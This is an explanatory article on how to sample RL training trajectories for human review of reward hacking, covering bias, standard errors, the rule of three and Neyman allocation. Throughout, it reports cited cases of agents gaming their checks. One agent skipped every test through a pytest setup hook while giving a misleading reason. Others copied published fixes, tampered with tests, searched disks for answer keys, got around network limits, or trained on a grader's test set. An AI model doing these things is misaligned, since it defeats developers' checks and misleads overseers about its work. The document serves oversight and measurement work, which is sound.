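# Sampling reinforcement-learning trajectories for human review of reward hacking: uniform, stratified and monitor-guided designs

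## What is being counted, and why people cannot read it all

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. Some agents learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer who wants to know how often this happened in a training run can have people read what the agent did, but a large run produces millions of attempts and a review team can read perhaps a thousand. Sampling for human review involves choosing which attempts the team reads and using their verdicts to calculate an estimate for the whole run.

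### Environments, checkers and hacks

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts of a reinforcement-learning setup. An environment consists of the actions an agent can take and the surroundings in which they take effect, such as a file system or a simulated website. A task adds a prompt that states a goal. A checker, which they call a "grader", scores the result. It may be a set of automated tests or a second language model with a marking scheme. In a typical coding task, the environment is a code repository with a known bug, the prompt asks for a fix, and the checker runs the tests. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's single attempt at a task. It includes the prompts, the agent's reasoning if the developer keeps it, the agent's actions, its tools' outputs and the final reward.

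A reward hack is a trajectory in which the agent seeks reward by exploiting the environment or its checker instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example from training. The agent had to make all the unit tests pass in a half-written repository. It reasoned that it could define a function, `pytest_runtest_setup`, which the test program calls before each test, and have that function skip every test. It added the three or four lines to a configuration file, and wrote in the skip message that it was skipping the tests because the component under test was unimplemented. With those lines in place, no test fails, so a checker that looks only for failures gives full reward.

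Hacks and wrong answers overlap only in part. An honest agent can write a faulty fix that passes weak tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as the special case of such false passes in which the agent actively exploits a leak. But an agent that downloads the project's published fix may submit flawless code. This is a hack because of how the agent got the code, so a reviewer has to read the trajectory to identify it. Even then, reviewers may disagree about what counts as a hack.

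### Training pays for the hacks nobody catches

A hack that slips past the checker does more than spoil a score, because the score goes back into the model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a large training run, shows the mechanism. The agent attempts each prompt 16 times. Each attempt then gets an advantage, the number that sets how hard training pushes the model toward that attempt or away from it. In its basic form the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group:

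A = R − R̄

Suppose fifteen honest attempts fail and one passes by cheating. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The cheat gets an advantage of +0.9375 and each honest attempt gets −0.0625, so training on this group strengthens only the cheating. If a grader catches the cheat and resets its reward to zero, as Xiaomi's does for confirmed hacks, all sixteen attempts have the same reward and the group has no effect on the model.

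In the training run that OpenAI describes, the agent found two hacks that each came to affect nearly all the training environments. The rate of hacking fell only after staff noticed the bugs and patched them by hand. Hacking learned in training also seems to carry over to other settings. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four exploited the test settings more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat on it.

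Some shortcuts are associated with higher pass rates than others. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of trajectories on its own training tasks, where the model passed 59.99% of the time overall. Trajectories in which the agent retrieved an existing solution made up 4.32% of the total and passed 72.34% of the time. Those in which it tampered with the tests made up 3.69% and passed 47.29% of the time. Many suspect trajectories therefore fail and receive no reward. The lower pass rate doesn't establish that tampering reduces the chance of passing, because agents may tamper when a task is already going badly.

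### How widespread it is in 2026

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests, but that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. The primary sources mostly support this. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the software company Cursor, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real repository bugs. The agent judged that 63% of the successful attempts had looked up the known fix. When Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access, that model's score dropped by 14.1 points and the older Opus 4.6's by less than one, though the drop did not grow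 comparably across GPT models. Rogero also cites a benchmark on which more capable models hacked less. The survey reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on a test set-up run by the evaluation organisation METR, but METR (2026) claims this only for the *detected* cheating rate. METR estimated the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, at about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

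Nearly all these numbers come from evaluations, where the model isn't trained on its rewards. Some come from tests designed to tempt the model. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven frontier agents hacked in 57.1% of runs on tasks with planted shortcuts, but that rate doesn't show how many such shortcuts a training run contains. Figures from training itself are scarcer. Xiaomi logged confirmed hacks in less than 2% of trajectories throughout its final training run, after repeatedly cleaning the environments, but the count was automated and omits any hacks the automation missed.

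### The volume of reading

Xiaomi's run used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 trajectories per training step. The report charts 30 steps, which comes to roughly 750,000 trajectories. Each is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) long, about the length of a novel, although much of the text is code and tool output. Reading two million trajectories at ten minutes each, an optimistic pace for records this long, would take about 333,000 hours, or about 167 working years. Reading a thousand would take one person about a month. The Qwen Team describes expert human review as faithful and robust but unable to scale.

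Developers therefore have a monitor score the trajectories before people review them. A monitor is an automated reader, usually a language model or a classifier, that gives each trajectory a suspicion score based on signs of reward hacking. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, a language model scored each of 1,300 trajectories from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marked a first exploit-shaped action, such as probing the checker, and 0.85 or more marked a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Scores on such a scale rank severity and need not be probabilities. A suspicion score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of trajectories scored 0.3 are hacks. Monitors also miss hacks and raise false alarms, so their raw count can't simply replace the human count.

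### Finding hacks and counting them

Reviewers have two jobs that compete for their time. One is finding hacks so that engineers can repair the environments. Reading a trajectory without a hack doesn't help with this, and neither does reading the tenth example of an exploit that somebody has already patched. Reviewers can follow any lead, including hunches and high monitor scores. METR took this approach for its June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Staff looked at abnormally high scores on one set of tasks, used a language model to flag runs on another, and read the runs those filters selected.

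The other job is estimating prevalence, the share of a stated population of trajectories that are reward hacks. Here an honest trajectory is also data, and the tenth copy of a known exploit counts as much as the first. The estimate depends on how trajectories were chosen for review. Reviewers who follow hunches can't tell what the unread trajectories contain, and METR warned that its own tally might be a significant underestimate. A team that chooses trajectories for the first job but publishes a percentage as a prevalence estimate will mislead its readers, even if it judged each trajectory carefully.

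### A share of what?

A prevalence figure means little without a defined population of runs. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broad collection of METR's software tasks. On one task from another suite, RE-Bench, the same model eventually hacked in every run METR generated.

The most common choice is whether to compute the hacking rate over all trajectories or only those that earned high reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues for counting only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise show a hacking rate of zero due to incompetence rather than honesty. That argument is sound for studying how the agent got its rewards, which is also closest to what training reinforces. It works less well for studying what the agent is inclined to try, because it excludes every attempt that failed.

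Many attempts at reward hacking fail. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard repository tasks in a sealed environment, with the network blocked and all later history removed, so that there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the version history and then across the whole disk, mostly on the hardest tasks. METR read every run in three task families where high scores had exposed cheating, and found far more hacks than the high scores alone had revealed, because many attempts had failed. A failed attempt earns no reward and so gets no direct reinforcement, but the same behaviour will earn reward in the next environment that leaks the answer.

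Reviewers can also count environments instead of trajectories. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 25% of 20 from the training collection R2E-Gym, accept an incorrect patch. Such weak checkers make hacks possible but don't show that any occurred. The share of environments with at least one actual hack can also differ greatly from the share of trajectories that contain one. If each of 1,000 environments produced a single hack in 2,000 attempts, every environment would be affected, but prevalence among trajectories would be 0.05%. A sample of a thousand trajectories is poorly suited to estimating the number of affected environments, because finding no hacks in a few trajectories from an environment doesn't show that it is unaffected, though a single hack proves that it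 is affected.

### The example run

An invented run with fixed numbers allows a fair comparison between sampling designs. The example run has 2,000,000 trajectories, of which 20,000 are reward hacks, and a budget of 1,000 human reviews. It counts successful hacks and failed attempts alike. Its developer can sort the trajectories by environment and reward:

| Group | Trajectories | Reward hacks | Prevalence |
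| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low reward | 1,200,000 | 1,200 | 0.10% |
| High reward, strong checker | 700,000 | 2,800 | 0.40% |
| High reward, weak checker | 100,000 | 16,000 | 16.00% |
| All | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 1.00% |

The same trajectories also carry suspicion scores from a monitor, which sort them into three score bands:

| Score band | Trajectories | Reward hacks | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
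| High | 40,000 | 14,000 | 35.00% |
| Middle | 160,000 | 4,000 | 2.50% |
| Low | 1,800,000 | 2,000 | 0.11% |
| All | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 1.00% |

In a real run, the developer would know the numbers in the first column before human review began, but would never know those in the second. We fix the second column here so that an estimate can be checked against the true value.

Hacks make up 1.00% of all trajectories but 2.35% of high-reward ones (18,800 in 800,000). The 1,200 hacks in the low-reward row are failed attempts. The weak-checker group holds 5% of the trajectories and 80% of the hacks, and the high score band holds 2% of the trajectories and 70% of the hacks. The low score band is hard to review because it holds a tenth of all hacks, but only one in 900 of its trajectories is a hack.

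### Bias, standard error and the 95% interval

Bias is the error that remains when a team's estimates are averaged over many repetitions of the same procedure. If the reviewers read 1,000 trajectories from the high score band and report the share of hacks as the prevalence of hacks in the whole run, they will get about 35% every time, although the true prevalence is 1.00%. Reading 10,000 would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be about 35%.

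A different sample of trajectories would give a somewhat different estimate of prevalence. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to sampling alone, measured here in percentage points. With a standard error of 0.2 points and no bias, most estimates for the example run would fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. Under a given design, reviewing four times as many trajectories halves the standard error.

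A 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A team with an estimate of 1.1% and a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would report about 0.7% to 1.5%. If many teams drew their own samples and built their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence. This assumes an unbiased design, because the calculation does not account for bias.

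The two errors combine through their squares:

(typical total error)² = bias² + (standard error)²

A design with a standard error of 0.1 points and a bias of 0.3 points has a root-mean-square error of about 0.32 points. An unbiased design with twice the standard error has a smaller root-mean-square error, 0.2 points, even though its confidence interval is twice as wide.

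## Position one: draw trajectories uniformly at random

The simplest design without selection bias gives every trajectory the same chance of review. For the example run, the developer numbers the trajectories from 1 to 2,000,000, has a random number generator pick 1,000 different numbers, and sends those trajectories to the reviewers. The sampling probability, which is the chance, fixed before review, that a given trajectory enters the sample, is 1 in 2,000 for all of them. If the reviewers find x hacks among n trajectories, the estimate of prevalence is

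p̂ = x / n

Each trajectory drawn has probability p, the true prevalence, of containing a hack. Over many repeated samples of n trajectories, the number with hacks, x, therefore averages np, and the estimate x/n averages p.

This holds only if the developer draws from the complete log and the reviewers finish every trajectory in the sample. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu describes how YouTube measures its share of rule-breaking videos and warns that leaving out unfinished reviews can make prevalence look too low if violating videos take longer to verify. The same could happen with trajectories, because an intricate exploit may take longer to confirm than a legitimate bug fix. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 10 hacks, and the reviewers set aside 50 trajectories that would take too long to judge, including 5 of the hacks. The estimate drops from 1.00% to 5 in 950, or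 0.53%.

### The case for uniform sampling

Uniform sampling doesn't rely on a monitor. People build monitors around the exploits they know, but an agent in training may find others. *MiMo-V2.6* gives this as a reason to keep auditing trajectories during training, even though Xiaomi had already screened the environments with an agent that looked for hacks. A new exploit that appears in 2% of trajectories will make up about 2% of a uniform sample, whatever score the monitor gives it.

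Estimating the hack rate from a uniform sample requires no weights. In a sample of 1,000, each hack adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. When a design draws some trajectories more often than others, each verdict has to be weighted in inverse proportion to its trajectory's sampling probability, so errors in the recorded probabilities lead to errors in the estimate. The reviewers may also have to explain to an outside auditor why one hack counted forty times as much as another.

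Reviewers can also reuse the sample to answer new questions. If someone later asks how often agents searched the disk for an answer key, whether or not they found one, reviewers can go back to the same 1,000 trajectories and count those that contain a search. If 300 do, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of about 1.4 points, a much smaller relative error than the sample can give for rare hacks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that supports separate figures by country, content age and part of the app. Pinterest weights its draw toward risky and widely seen content, so uniform sampling isn't the only design that allows reuse. But a sample weighted toward one kind of violation may contain few examples of another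 kind that nobody had considered when the sample was drawn.

Under uniform sampling, small groups get small samples. In the example run, the weak-checker group would supply about 50 of the 1,000 reviews and 8 of the hacks. With exactly those counts, the 95% interval for the prevalence of hacking within the group runs from 7% to 29%.

A uniform sample with human verdicts can also test any monitor, including one built later, provided its builders don't tune it on those trajectories. The test measures the monitor's sensitivity, the share of true hacks that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of honest trajectories that it flags. If a monitor flags everything in the high score band of the example run, the sample should contain about 7 flagged hacks out of 10 and about 13 false alarms among 990 honest trajectories. Those counts give a false positive rate of 1.3% (95% interval 0.7%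 to 2.2%) and a sensitivity of 70% (95% interval 35% to 93%). The test is fair, but ten hacks are too few to tell a good monitor from a mediocre one. A sample of only flagged trajectories couldn't measure sensitivity, because it would contain none of the hacks the monitor missed.

### Deriving the standard error

Let Y be 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest trajectory. A trajectory drawn at random has Y = 1 with probability p, so the mean of Y is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

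p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The first term covers the hacks, which lie 1 − p above the mean, and the second covers the honest trajectories, which lie p below it. The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of hacks in n draws has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², and the square root of the result is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

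For the example run, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.00315, or 0.315 percentage points. About 96% of such samples would contain between 4 and 16 hacks, giving a reported prevalence between 0.4% and 1.6%. The formula doesn't include the size of the run, so a run a hundred times as large would need no more reviews for the same precision. The true error is slightly smaller because the developer never picks the same trajectory twice, but the difference is negligible for 1,000 reviews out of 2,000,000.

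A developer who finds 10 hacks in 1,000 trajectories could report an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method approximates the distribution of the count with a symmetric bell curve, which fits small counts badly. With 3 hacks in 1,000, the lower limit falls below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations of 100 questions and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Those simulations spread the true accuracy evenly between 0 and 1, and rare events are a harder case for these intervals.

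The exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, does not use the bell-curve approximation. For 10 hacks in 1,000, it includes every value of p for which the chance of 10 or more hacks and the chance of 10 or fewer are both at least 2.5%. The resulting interval, 0.48% to 1.83%, extends further above the 1% estimate than below it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method guarantees its stated coverage but is conservative, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

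The formula also assumes that the developer draws trajectories one at a time. Reviewers would have fewer tasks to learn if they picked prompts and read all 16 attempts at each, but attempts at the same prompt often share an exploit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at one task. If a team reads whole groups of m attempts, and the verdicts within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 16 attempts and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 8.5, and the standard error in the example run rises from 0.315 to about 0.92 points.

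### The cost of rarity

Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to

1 / √(np)

The expected number of hacks in the sample is np, so relative precision depends almost entirely on how many hacks the reviewers find. Ten hacks give a relative standard error of about 32%. Liu's rule of thumb at YouTube is that a relative error of at most 20% takes roughly 100 positives. This matches the formula if "error" means the 95% margin, because with 100 hacks the standard error is 10% of the estimate, and 1.96 times that is just under 20%. To expect 100 hacks, reviewers need to review 100/p trajectories.

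| True prevalence | Expected hacks in 1,000 reviews | Standard error (points) | Chance of finding none | Reviews needed for about 100 hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 0.315 | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.100 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.032 | 90% | 1,000,000 |

The standard error shrinks as hacks get rarer, but when only 0.01% of trajectories contain hacks, it is three times the prevalence. At ten minutes per trajectory, 10,000 reviews would take one person about ten months, and a million would take more than 80 years.

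Developers do encounter rates this low. For the system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. A uniform sample of 1,000 episodes would have had a 61% chance of containing no attempts. Anthropic could estimate these rates because language models did most of the reading, so its figures have the same gap as Xiaomi's automated count.

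### When the reviewers find nothing

Finding no hacks in 1,000 reviews doesn't show that the run is clean. If prevalence is p, the chance that n draws contain no hack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest prevalence that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. For 1,000 reviews without a hack, the upper limit is 0.3%, or 6,000 hacks in a run of 2,000,000 trajectories. The two-sided exact interval has a higher upper limit, 0.37%, because it puts only 2.5% of the risk of error on the upper side, where the rule of three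 puts the full 5%.

When reviewers find no reward hacking, the upper limit on its rate depends only on how many trajectories they read, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. A team that finds none in 100 trajectories gets a limit of 3%, while a team that finds none in 10,000 gets 0.03%, even if the true rate is the same in both runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety. Regulators call for the rule of three when no case of a given side effect occurs in a trial, which can make the side effect seem more common than it is.

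*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution reflecting existing knowledge, and updating it with the new data. A developer could base the prior on earlier runs in the same environments, but that would be risky where one new exploit can spread through nearly all the environments, as happened twice in the run that OpenAI described.

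### How Meta publishes prevalence

Social media companies have published estimates of this kind for years. Facebook (2019) compared the prevalence of harmful content to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines prevalence as the share of content views that showed violating content. It counts views because people may see one post a million times and another not at all. Reviewers label a sample of views by hand, and Meta publishes a 95% range. Google's *Transparency Report* includes a similar figure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, also estimated from a reviewed sample of views.

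Meta illustrates its method with a range of 0.18% to 0.20%, or 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. By the formula above, a uniform sample would need roughly 700,000 reviews to produce a range that narrow. For some types of violation, Meta reduces uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, rather than uniformly.

When a violation is very rare, Meta's reviewers find too few examples to estimate a range, so the company publishes only an upper limit, such as no more than 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. Under the rule of three, finding no violations in 7,500 uniform draws would support that limit. Meta cautions that such limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence.

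Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe the problem from inside Facebook. Each policy area received about 1,000 new human labels a day, and in some areas the prevalence of violations was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On many days the reviewers found no violations, even though the company used machine-learning scores to help choose the items. The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, redraws many samples from the labelled data and records how much the estimate varies. If the labelled data contain no violations, every redraw gives an estimate of zero, which wrongly suggests there is no uncertainty.

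Meta's prevalence ranges account for sampling error but not for changes in how reviewers judge. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

### Time spent on honest trajectories

The main objection to uniform sampling is that reviewers spend nearly all their time on trajectories without hacks. In the example run, about 990 of the 1,000 reviews cover such trajectories, which takes 165 hours at ten minutes each. The engineers get about ten hacks to work from, eight of them probably from environments with weak checkers. Random draws from the high score band would turn up ten hacks in about 29 reviews. Liu rejects uniform sampling as the main design because it finds too few violations, and Dobi and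 colleagues reject it for the same reason.

Both still allow for draws that ignore the scores, though. Liu suggests giving the plain distribution a share of 0.1 to 0.5 in YouTube's weighted design, so that videos with low scores still get enough reviews. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it compares estimates from samples based on the old and new scores, and it can add a sample that uses no scores.

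A developer could reserve 200 of the 1,000 reviews in the example run for a uniform sample. This sample alone would estimate prevalence poorly, with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points, but it could catch exploits that the monitor misses. If the monitor scored a further exploit as harmless and that exploit had spread to 2% of trajectories, the 200 reviews would have a 98% chance of including at least one case. For an exploit in 0.1% of trajectories, the chance would be only 18%, so a developer who wants to rule out rare exploits that the monitor misses has to read many more of the trajectories with low scores.

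## Position two: stratify by environment and reward

Before anyone reads a trajectory, the developer knows which environment it came from and what reward it earned. Unlike uniform sampling, stratified sampling uses this information to sort the run's trajectories into strata, which are groups fixed before sampling, and then draws a set number at random from each. For the example run, the strata are the three groups in the first table: low reward, high reward with a strong checker, and high reward with a weak checker.

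### Where the hacks are

Hacks can be concentrated in a few tasks. In 1,215 runs of an early version of o3, METR found 47 hacks, all in five tasks or task families that accounted for only 97 of the runs. The concentration partly reflects uneven review, because METR read every run in only three of the five.

Some of the causes are visible without opening a transcript. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, and a developer can record whether this is true of each environment. A developer can also test the checkers for exploits before training. Rajan tested checkers this way and found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from one benchmark and 2 of 62 from another. Trajectory length may be worth recording too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests agents on series of text games and measures hacking over the whole series,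 because hacking often emerges only after the agent has accumulated context.

Reward is a weaker guide. Successful hacks earn high reward, but so do honest solutions. METR could search for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, but not on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score exceeds 1. Many attempted hacks fail and end up in the low-reward stratum.

Poor sorting makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the developer mistakes a weak checker for a strong one, hacks of that checker fall in the strong-checker stratum, where random sampling still counts them in the right proportion.

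### The estimator and its variance

Let stratum h hold a share W_h of all trajectories, and suppose the reviewers find x_h hacks in n_h trajectories drawn at random from it. The stratified estimate multiplies each stratum's hack rate by its share of the population and adds the results:

p̂ = Σ W_h × (x_h / n_h)

Each stratum's sample is a small uniform sample, so its rate has variance p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, where p_h is the true rate in the stratum. Multiplying a rate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h², and because the developer draws from each stratum independently, the variances add up:

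variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The developer knows the shares exactly from the log and chooses the n_h. Most of the practical difficulty comes from not knowing the p_h.

### Two ways to divide 1,000 reviews

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the trajectories. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts:

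n_h ∝ W_h × √( p_h(1 − p_h) )

For the example run, the two rules give very different samples:

| Group | Share of run | Proportional: reviews | Proportional: expected hacks | Neyman: reviews | Neyman: expected hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low reward | 60% | 600 | 0.6 | 319 | 0.3 |
| High reward, strong checker | 35% | 350 | 1.4 | 372 | 1.5 |
| High reward, weak checker | 5% | 50 | 8.0 | 309 | 49.4 |
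| All | 100% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 51.2 |
| Standard error (points) | | | 0.295 | | 0.188 |

A uniform sample has a standard error of 0.315 points, so proportional allocation barely improves on it. It only removes the random variation in how many trajectories come from each group. A uniform sample would usually contain between 36 and 64 weak-checker trajectories, and proportional allocation fixes the number at 50. But the number of hacks among those 50 still typically varies by two or three around an average of eight, and this accounts for 77% of the remaining variance.

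The algebra gives the same answer. The variance of a single uniform draw, 0.0099, splits into 0.0087 from differences within the groups and 0.0012 from differences between the groups' rates. Proportional allocation removes only the second part, 12% of the total. Even in the weak-checker group, 84% of trajectories are honest, so knowing a trajectory's group still leaves its verdict uncertain.

Neyman allocation reduces the larger part by moving reviews to the strata where verdicts vary most. One more review in stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². Under proportional allocation, an extra review in the weak-checker group lowers it about 134 times as much as one in the low-reward group. Moving reviews from the low-reward group to the weak-checker group therefore keeps lowering the variance until an extra review would help equally in either group, and solving for that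 point gives Neyman's formula. In the example run, this allocation makes 1,000 reviews as precise as about 2,800 uniformly sampled ones.

Engineers also get five times as many hacks to work from and a usable estimate of the hack rate in the weak-checker group. With 309 reviews in that group, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 20%, compared with 7% to 29% under uniform sampling.

The weights matter more under Neyman allocation. About 5% of the reviewed trajectories are hacks, so dividing hacks by reviews gives five times the true prevalence. In the weighted estimate, a hack from the low-reward group adds 0.188 points and one from the weak-checker group adds 0.016.

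### Guessing the rates beforehand

Neyman's formula requires the hack rates that the review is supposed to discover. The textbook remedy is to review a few trajectories from each stratum as a pilot and put the estimated rates into the formula, but a small pilot can produce a very poor allocation. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies this problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control, and extends the results to stratified designs. If all the pilot outcomes in one arm of the experiment are identical, that arm's estimated variance is zero and the formula gives it no observations in the main study. In simulations based on real field experiments, a pilot of 30 made the average loss of precision infinite in six of nine cases.

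When hacks are rare, the pilot reviews in a stratum will usually all have the same outcome. Suppose the developer spends 99 reviews of the example run on a pilot, 33 per stratum. There is an 85% chance that neither the low-reward nor the strong-checker sample contains a hack. Under Neyman's formula, all 901 remaining reviews would then go to the weak-checker group. If the developer counted the other groups as clean, the estimate would centre on 0.80%, with a 95% interval of about 0.68% to 0.92%, which excludes the true value of 1.00%.

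Every stratum must get at least one review, because an estimate is unbiased only if every trajectory has some chance of being sampled. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube. If a group of videos had no violations in past samples and the analyst sets its rate to zero, the design stops sampling that group, so nobody finds out if violations start to appear there.

Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that the formula can do worse than an even split when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values contribute most of the variance. Verdicts on rare hacks are heavy-tailed in this sense. Kurtosis, the usual measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a normal distribution and about 1,000 for a verdict that is positive once in a thousand trajectories.

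Rough guesses of the rates are good enough. The formula uses the square root of the rate, so a fourfold error in a small rate causes only about a twofold error in the allocation, and precision changes slowly near the best allocation. If the developer assumed 15% for the weak-checker group and 0.5% for each of the others, the reviews would split 499, 291 and 210, with a standard error of 0.200 points instead of 0.188. An even split of 333 reviews per group also gives 0.188 to three decimals. This is partly luck, because Neyman's split happens to be nearly even here, but an even split is still a sensible default when the developer has deliberately separated out a small group of risky environments.

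A minimum assumed rate, such as the 0.5% above, also guarantees every stratum some reviews. Yamin's more formal rule builds a confidence interval for each variance and chooses the allocation with the best worst case within those intervals, so a small pilot changes the design only a little. For a total budget of 1,000, Yamin suggests a pilot of about 100. With hacks this rare, the developer would learn something about the weak-checker group from a pilot that size, but almost nothing about the other two.

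Scarce hacks can also make the reported interval too narrow. A typical Neyman sample from the example run might contain 0, 1 and 49 hacks in the three groups, for an estimate of 0.89%. Using the observed rates in the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.140 percentage points, compared with the true 0.188, because the low-reward group's estimated variance is zero. Liu found similar underestimates at YouTube and recommends the stratified Wilson interval, which adds a few imaginary positives and negatives to each stratum. The number added depends on the width of the overall interval.

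### How many strata

Liu cites the statistician William Cochran's advice to use at most six or seven strata, and a later textbook's advice that going beyond five to ten gains little. Liu was dividing videos by a classifier's score, as the next design does with score bands, but adding strata also has diminishing returns in the example run. With two strata, the weak-checker group and everything else, Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 0.196 points. Splitting the larger group into low and high reward reduces this only to 0.188.

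Extra strata help only when they separate trajectories with different hack rates, and their number grows quickly. Two reward levels, three grades of checker and five phases of training make 30 strata with about 33 reviews each. In a stratum where one trajectory in a thousand is a hack, 33 reviews have a 3% chance of finding one. Estimating a stratum's variance also requires at least two reviews from it.

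### Strata read in full

A developer can also have people read every trajectory in a small stratum, such as the runs with the highest scores, so that sampling adds no error for that stratum. When a sample covers a sizeable part of a stratum, the variance term is multiplied by 1 − n_h/N_h, where n_h is the number of trajectories sampled and N_h is the number in the stratum. This factor is zero when every trajectory is read.

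Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a narrow example. People validated every trial with a maximum score, but only in a set of automated AI research tasks that Anthropic used to test the finished model's capabilities. For the training run, several researchers instead reviewed automated summaries and related transcripts. In the research tasks, the model used two hacks that Anthropic had not seen there before. It moved its computation into a function that ran outside the timer, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test set. Reading the top trials protects a reported best score from such hacks, but it doesn't show how often the model attempted them in trials that scored lower.

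Reading every trajectory in a tiny stratum also does little for the overall estimate. Suppose 200 trajectories in the example run have suspiciously high scores, and reviewers read them all and find 150 hacks. Those hacks account for exactly 0.0075 percentage points of prevalence. Only 800 reviews are left for the rest of the run, so the standard error rises from 0.188 to about 0.210 percentage points. Finding the 150 hacks may well be useful enough to the engineers to justify the loss of precision.

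The developer should choose such strata before the review starts. METR found cheating in three RE-Bench task families and only then chose to read all of their runs, counting 39 hacks in 73 runs. Its rate for RE-Bench as a whole, 39 in 128, is best read as a lower bound because it treats the other 55 runs as clean, although METR had checked them only for high scores.

### When reviewers read only some environments

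METR notes that recognising a hack can require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. Reading 20 trajectories from each of 50 environments is therefore appealing, because reviewers have to learn only 50 tasks instead of nearly a thousand.

Statisticians call this cluster sampling. It draws from only some groups, so the estimate depends on which ones the developer happened to pick, whereas stratification draws from every group and so keeps differences between groups from adding to the error. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor as for repeated attempts at one prompt.

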